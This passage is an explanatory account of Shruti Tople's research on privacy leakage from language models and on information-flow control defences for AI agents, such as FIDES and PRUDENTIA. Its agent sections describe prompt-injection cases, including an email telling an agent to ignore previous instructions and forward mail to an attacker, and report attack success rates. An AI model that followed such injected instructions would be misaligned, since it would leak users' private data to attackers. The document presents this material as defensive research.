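Differential privacy with ε = 8 guarantees almost no protection against membership inference, since it allows an attacker an advantage of up to 0.999, but in practice it reduced the attack to guessing. It hid PII less well. PII inference was still 8% accurate, eight times the accuracy of guessing, and on the Yelp reviews the share of PII extracted fell only by about half, from 13.6% to 6.5%.

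Differential privacy protects individual records, but the same address can appear in many of them. If it appears in 50 emails, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each email weakens to ε = 5 for the address. Lukas and colleagues found that personally identifiable information (PII) that appeared twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often. In models trained without a defence, even PII that appeared only once could leak. They never observed this in the differentially private models.

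The zeros for scrubbing are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers used the same tagger to remove PII from the training data and to look for it in the model's output. A name that the tagger missed in the data could easily be missed again in the output. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and concluded that scrubbing can't fully prevent leakage. They cited a tagger that finds 97% of names in clinical notes, which would leave 300 out of every 10,000 in the training data. Scrubbing also did little against membership inference, so a company worried about both risks would need both defences and have to accept a less accurate model.

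### Turning an attack into an estimate of epsilon

A training method can have a nearly meaningless privacy guarantee and still withstand an attack, which raises the question of how much privacy it provides in practice. Tople had studied this question with Stephanie Hyland in 2019. In 2022, Tople, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin, Lukas Wutschitz and colleagues developed a more precise way to measure this privacy in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*. The three were joint main authors, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023.

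Differential privacy limits how accurate any attack can be, so a successful attack shows that ε must be above a certain value. If FPR is the attack's false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate, then

ε ≥ max { ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR), ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) }.

If δ is zero and an attack wrongly flags 5% of non-members and misses 20% of members, the lower bound on ε is the larger of ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.77, and ln(0.95/0.20), or about 1.56. The training method's ε must therefore be at least 2.77, even if its designers calculated a smaller value.

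In practice, researchers estimate the error rates from repeated trials, and strictly speaking each trial requires training a new model. Suppose an attack misses 35 of 100 members and wrongly flags 25 of 100 non-members. The formula gives an ε of 0.96, but with so few trials the true value could be quite different. One existing approach calculates a range for each error rate separately and then combines the extremes, which here gives a 90% interval for ε of 0.30 to 1.49. This interval is wider than necessary because the two error rates are unlikely to both be at their extremes.

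The Bayesian method calculates how probable each pair of error rates is, given the results of the trials. It converts every pair into a value of ε and keeps the middle 90% of the resulting distribution, which in the same example runs from 0.52 to 1.27. For an attack with 60% accuracy, estimating ε to within 0.15 took just over 500 trials instead of about 1,500.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tested a shortcut that runs many trials on each model. For an image classifier trained with differential privacy, 1,000 trials on ten models gave almost the same estimate as training 1,000 models. Without differential privacy, the shortcut underestimated the leak.

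The image classifier had a theoretical guarantee of ε = 10. The estimated range was only 0.005 to 0.17 for randomly chosen images, but 0.15 to 6.4 for the most exposed ones. For those exposed images, the older methods gave a range of zero to infinity. The average result is reassuring for most people in the data, but it is a poor guide to the risk for people with unusual records.

A low estimate also shows only that one attack failed. *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) proposes another Bayesian method and warns that assuming any one attack is the strongest can make researchers overconfident about privacy.

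*Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024), with Tople as fourth of six authors, limits how much a model can leak without running any attacks. For the standard method of differentially private training, it gives a simple formula for an upper limit on the success of membership inference. The formula is orders of magnitude faster to compute than existing techniques, but it is unreliable when training adds little noise. The paper also derives a separate limit for attribute inference, which lets a company worried only about that attack add less noise and keep a more accurate model.

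### The Canary's Echo

All these methods assume the attacker can query the model or see its parameters. But a company might keep the model private and release only text it generates. For example, the company could fine-tune a model on customers' reviews, use it to generate thousands of artificial ones, and give those to a team building a classifier. The artificial reviews may seem safe to share because no customer wrote them.

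In *The Canary's Echo*, presented at ICML, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic text generated by a language model leaks information about the model's training data. Tople was the fourth of five authors. The last was Reza Shokri of NUS, who had taken part in Tople's 2021 panel and now also listed Microsoft as an affiliation.

The auditor plants a canary in some training sets and not in others, then tries to tell which sets contain it using only the synthetic text. Searching that text for the canary isn't enough, because it may never appear there. One attack builds a very simple language model from the synthetic text, based on how often one word follows another, and calculates how probable the canary is under that model. The auditor compares the result with scores from reference models trained with and without the canary. If the canary is unusually probable, it was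 likely in the training data.

Ordinary canaries work poorly for auditing synthetic text. When auditors can query the model, the best canaries are strange sequences of words, because a model is unlikely to assign them a high probability unless it has memorised them. But a model asked to write film reviews is unlikely to begin with a strange sequence, so memorising one has little effect on the reviews. An auditor who used such a canary could wrongly conclude that the synthetic text was safe.

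A canary that looks like any other review does affect what the model writes, but the model would have written similar things anyway. Meeus and colleagues therefore gave their canaries a normal beginning and a strange ending, as in the invented example "a warm and funny film about copper violets negotiating rent". The model often starts reviews with words like "a warm and funny film about", and each time it does, there is a small chance that it will continue with part of the memorised ending. Even a few extra appearances of "copper violets" in thousands of reviews could reveal that the canary was in the training data.

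This design made the attacks on synthetic text more powerful. In the paper's main results table, attacks that saw only the synthetic text reached AUCs of 0.74 and 0.68 on two datasets, slightly above its headline figures of 0.71 and 0.66. These scores are well above guessing but far from certain identification, and planted canaries don't directly measure the risk to an ordinary customer. Still, the results show that synthetic text isn't automatically private. Differential privacy offers a solution, because its guarantee for a model also covers anything the model generates.

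### Leakage in more recent studies

The 2023 GPT-2 results are useful for comparing attacks and defences, but they are a poor guide to how much current models leak. Fine-tuning also tends to expose data more than pre-training, the initial training on a huge collection of text, because fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest known attacks to pre-training. The researchers trained models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using more than 20 billion tokens of web text for the reference models the attack requires. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, compared with 0.96 for the undefended GPT-2 model that Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned on court cases. The comparison is rough because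 the two studies used different attacks and data. The largest model in the 2025 study is also far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026, so the result doesn't show how much those leak.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction from fine-tuned models rises sharply once an example appears often enough in the training data. The number of repetitions required varies substantially between models, and even between training runs, so a company can't rely on a fixed number of copies being safe. The study also found that membership inference scores don't reliably predict which examples an attacker can extract, whereas Lukas and colleagues had found that sentences vulnerable to one attack were usually vulnerable to the other. The newer result suggests that auditors who want to know whether a model will reveal a particular address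 should try to extract it directly.

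## Information-flow control for AI agents and Tople's current role, 2023–2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that search a mailbox or send a message. It reads private documents as it works, so it can leak an address that was never in its training data, either by repeating it or by emailing it to a stranger. Scrubbing and differentially private training don't protect these documents, because the agent often needs their exact contents to do its job.

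Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which is text in a document, email or web page that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains instructions to ignore the agent's previous instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat only the request as a command. Filters and special training make this mistake rarer but can't rule it out.

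From 2023, Tople and colleagues at Microsoft worked on information-flow control, a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. It attaches labels to data, carries them through a computation, and uses them to block forbidden actions. A secrecy label records who may read a piece of data, and an independent trust label records whether an attacker could have written it. For example, a company's payroll is usually both secret and trustworthy, while a public web page is neither.

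### Who may read what

*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) addresses secrecy and leaves trust labels to future work. Tople was sixth of its nine authors, who included her earlier collaborators Köpf, Zanella-Béguelin, Salem and Paverd. In the paper, each document's label is the list of people allowed to read it. If several colleagues write a report with an AI assistant, the assistant should use only documents that all of them may read.

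The goal is non-interference, which means that all other documents have no effect on the output. Write D_U for the documents that every member of a group U may read. If two collections D and D′ have the same D_U, then for every query x and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S].

Non-interference resembles differential privacy with ε and δ both set to zero. A model trained with those settings could learn nothing from the private data, whereas non-interference still lets a group benefit from everything it has permission to read.

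One way to achieve it is to train a separate model for every group, but 20 people can form more than a million groups. Wutschitz and colleagues preferred retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged and looks up permitted documents when a question arrives. If someone loses access to a document, the change takes effect without retraining.

They tested this by having GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, predict the abstracts of journal articles, treating the authors as users. Given the first tenth of each abstract, the unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.9, and fine-tuning on all the articles lowered it only to 10.6. Retrieval from the authors' own articles lowered it to 7.79. That figure overstates the benefit of retrieval because those articles included the one whose abstract the model was predicting. Without that article, perplexity was 9.71, still better than with fine-tuning.

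### Label creep

An answer that draws on several documents also needs a label, and the traditional rule gives it the strictest combination of the documents' labels. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. The rule also treats the answer as untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

The rule is safe, but labels can only get stricter, which researchers call label creep. Once an assistant reads one web page, everything it writes in the rest of the conversation counts as untrusted, including a calendar entry unrelated to the page.

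Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, relaxed the rule by keeping only the labels of inputs that the answer needs. Tople was seventh of ten authors. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City, and a search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. The procedure is as follows:

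1. The model answers with both pages in front of it.
2. The system calculates how probable the same answer would be with only the trusted page.
3. If perplexity rises by no more than a set tolerance, the system discards the answer and runs the model again on the trusted page alone.
4. The user gets the new answer, labelled as trusted.

The second run keeps this safe because it produces the final answer without including the untrusted page. If the check in step 2 goes wrong, even because an attacker manipulated it, the answer may be worse, but no untrusted text gets into it.

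Testing every combination of 14 documents would take 16,384 checks. With two labels, trusted and untrusted, there is only one smaller set to try, although the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

The researchers used Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. On artificial personal records, the method identified exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for only 2% of questions with the smaller version and 13% with the larger. On news articles, which were harder, the method relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.

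Siddiqui and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that their method computes labels but does not enforce anything.

### FIDES

Manuel Costa of Microsoft and eight co-authors added the enforcement in May 2025 with a system named FIDES. Tople was the seventh author, and the others included Aashish Kolluri and Mark Russinovich, also of Microsoft.

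An agent works in a loop. The model requests a tool call, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model chooses the next step. FIDES puts its checks in the ordinary software, where no wording in an email can change them. Every tool result arrives with a trust label and a list of permitted readers, and before each tool call the software compares the labels with a policy. Two rules do most of the work:

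- **Trusted action:** the call goes ahead only if the decision to make it came from a context free of untrusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** data goes out only to people on its list of readers.

An operator can require both rules or, for tools that send data, accept either.

On their own, these checks would suffer badly from label creep. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next action. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planner's model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second, isolated model summarise it. An injected instruction can corrupt that summary but can't trigger other actions, because the isolated model has no tools.

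Sometimes the planner needs information from the text. It can open the variable, after which the planner's whole context counts as untrusted, or it can send the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A policy may accept the answer as safe enough because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or no.

Suppose Alice's assistant fetches an email from an outside supplier, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send Alice's budget to an attacker. Alice then asks the assistant to send the budget, which only she and Bob may read. In this example, the policy accepts either rule, and the budget stays in its own variable.

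| Has the planner read the email? | Recipient | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Bob | Pass | Pass | Sent |
| No | Carol, an outside accountant | Pass | Fail | Sent |
| Yes | The attacker | Fail | Fail | Blocked |
| Yes | Bob | Fail | Pass | Sent |
| Yes | Carol | Fail | Fail | Blocked |

If the planner hasn't read the email, Carol gets the budget even though she isn't on the list, because the software treats the disclosure as Alice's own decision. A policy that required both rules would prevent this. Once the planner has read the email, the software can no longer determine whether a request came from Alice or the supplier, so it blocks Carol even if Alice really did ask. An injection could still make the assistant send the budget to Bob at the wrong moment, but Bob is allowed to read it.

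Without variables, Bob couldn't get it either. Alice and the supplier may read the email, and Alice and Bob may read the budget, so only Alice may read a context that contains both texts.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and books a large meeting room only if the report mentions redundancies. Anyone who sees the booking learns something about the report, although none of its text has moved. Preventing this would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent reads a secret. The guarantee also excludes timing and the length of network packets, so the side channels that Tople studied in enclaves would remain a problem. It assumes that the labels and policies are right, and that the user and the tools' code are trustworthy.

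Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none did. (The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three, which the researchers inspected and rejected.)

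The researchers got that zero partly because they had labelled as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks target. A real operator can't know in advance where attackers will write.

Security also cost a lot of completed tasks. These figures are for GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
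| Labels and checks, no variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. In most of the failures, the checks worked as designed. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what a prompt injection is meant to make it do. In other failures, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled variables better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Current models are far stronger than either, so these completion rates are probably out of date.

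### Planning around the policy

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), on which Tople was seventh of eight authors, argued that comparisons like this one are unfair to secure agents. Undefended agents complete more tasks on benchmarks, but in practice people supervise them. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for instance, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call fails the policy check.

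The researchers therefore measured autonomy in two ways. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed across all completed tasks. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with zero, one and four approvals, and fails the last. Its load is 5, its TCR@0 is 25% and its TCR@1 is 50%. With unlimited approvals, its TCR is 75%.

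Their agent, PRUDENTIA, runs on top of FIDES and leaves its enforcement unchanged. The planner now has the policy for each tool and the current label of its own context, so it can look for a way to complete the task without violating a policy. Before opening a variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it intends to make next.

It can also ask the user to endorse a text as trustworthy. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, they get one request for approval instead of ten. But if the email contains an injection, endorsing it means that every resulting action can go ahead without review. Kolluri and colleagues left the design of these requests to future work. The design matters because people who see too many security prompts start to approve them without reading.

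On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked about every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA had a load of 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). The load counts only approvals in completed tasks, so failing more tasks lowers it, but PRUDENTIA still needed about 46% fewer approvals per completed task.

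No real users took part. The researchers counted the calls that failed a check and assumed a person would approve them, so the results show how often PRUDENTIA would interrupt someone, but not how well that person would judge the calls.

They also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites. PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Without a defense, attackers diverted the agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and the site. But this was an easy case for PRUDENTIA because the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read what strangers have written.

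### Costs and limits

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted FIDES to agents that operate a computer and found that it added 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. A version based on CaMeL, a rival defence, added 1.88 times as many and completed a comparable share of tasks. CaMeL plans the whole task at the start, whereas FIDES calls the planner again at every step with the full history. Costa and colleagues had acknowledged that they hadn't optimised FIDES for efficiency, but some of the overhead comes from the step-by-step design that lets it change its plan in response to what it finds.

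Label creep also remains a problem. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents that pass labelled data to one another. Strict labels spread less in teams with more direct links, because fewer messages went through intermediaries, but no arrangement prevented label creep. The researchers concluded that agents also need controlled ways to relax labels. Their simulation had no such mechanism and didn't hide data in variables, so it supports the case for measures like those in FIDES and PRUDENTIA but doesn't test how well they work.

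*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues, as Tople's group does, that the security checks belong outside the model. But it lists tracking labels through a language model as an open problem, along with deciding which pieces of text should have their own label.

Labels also miss some harmful mistakes. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is asked for Joyce's health records, can't find them and returns Jake's. A list of permitted readers won't stop this if the user has permission to read both. Their system tracks which record each value came from, so a policy can require that the record belong to the right patient. But someone has to write policies for each kind of task. The researchers had a language model draft most of them, then checked them by hand.

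A few attacks may be beyond any defence of this type. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes cases that remained across four independent systems. In one, an agent quotes hotel reviews word for word, including text planted by an attacker. Costa and colleagues had excluded this case from the scope of their policies. In another, a document contains an attacker's instruction to make a payment. If the user has asked the agent to follow that document, the instruction and the user's request lead to the same action, and a label can't separate them.

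### Current role

In July 2026, Microsoft Research's profile listed Tople as a Principal Researcher in the "Azure Research – Microsoft Research" group. The 2023 paper with Wutschitz had already listed Tople's affiliation as Azure Research in the UK. The profile describes Tople's work as measuring how much information machine-learning models leak and reducing that leakage while keeping the models useful. It doesn't mention agents, although the FIDES paper had appeared more than a year earlier, so the description may be out of date.
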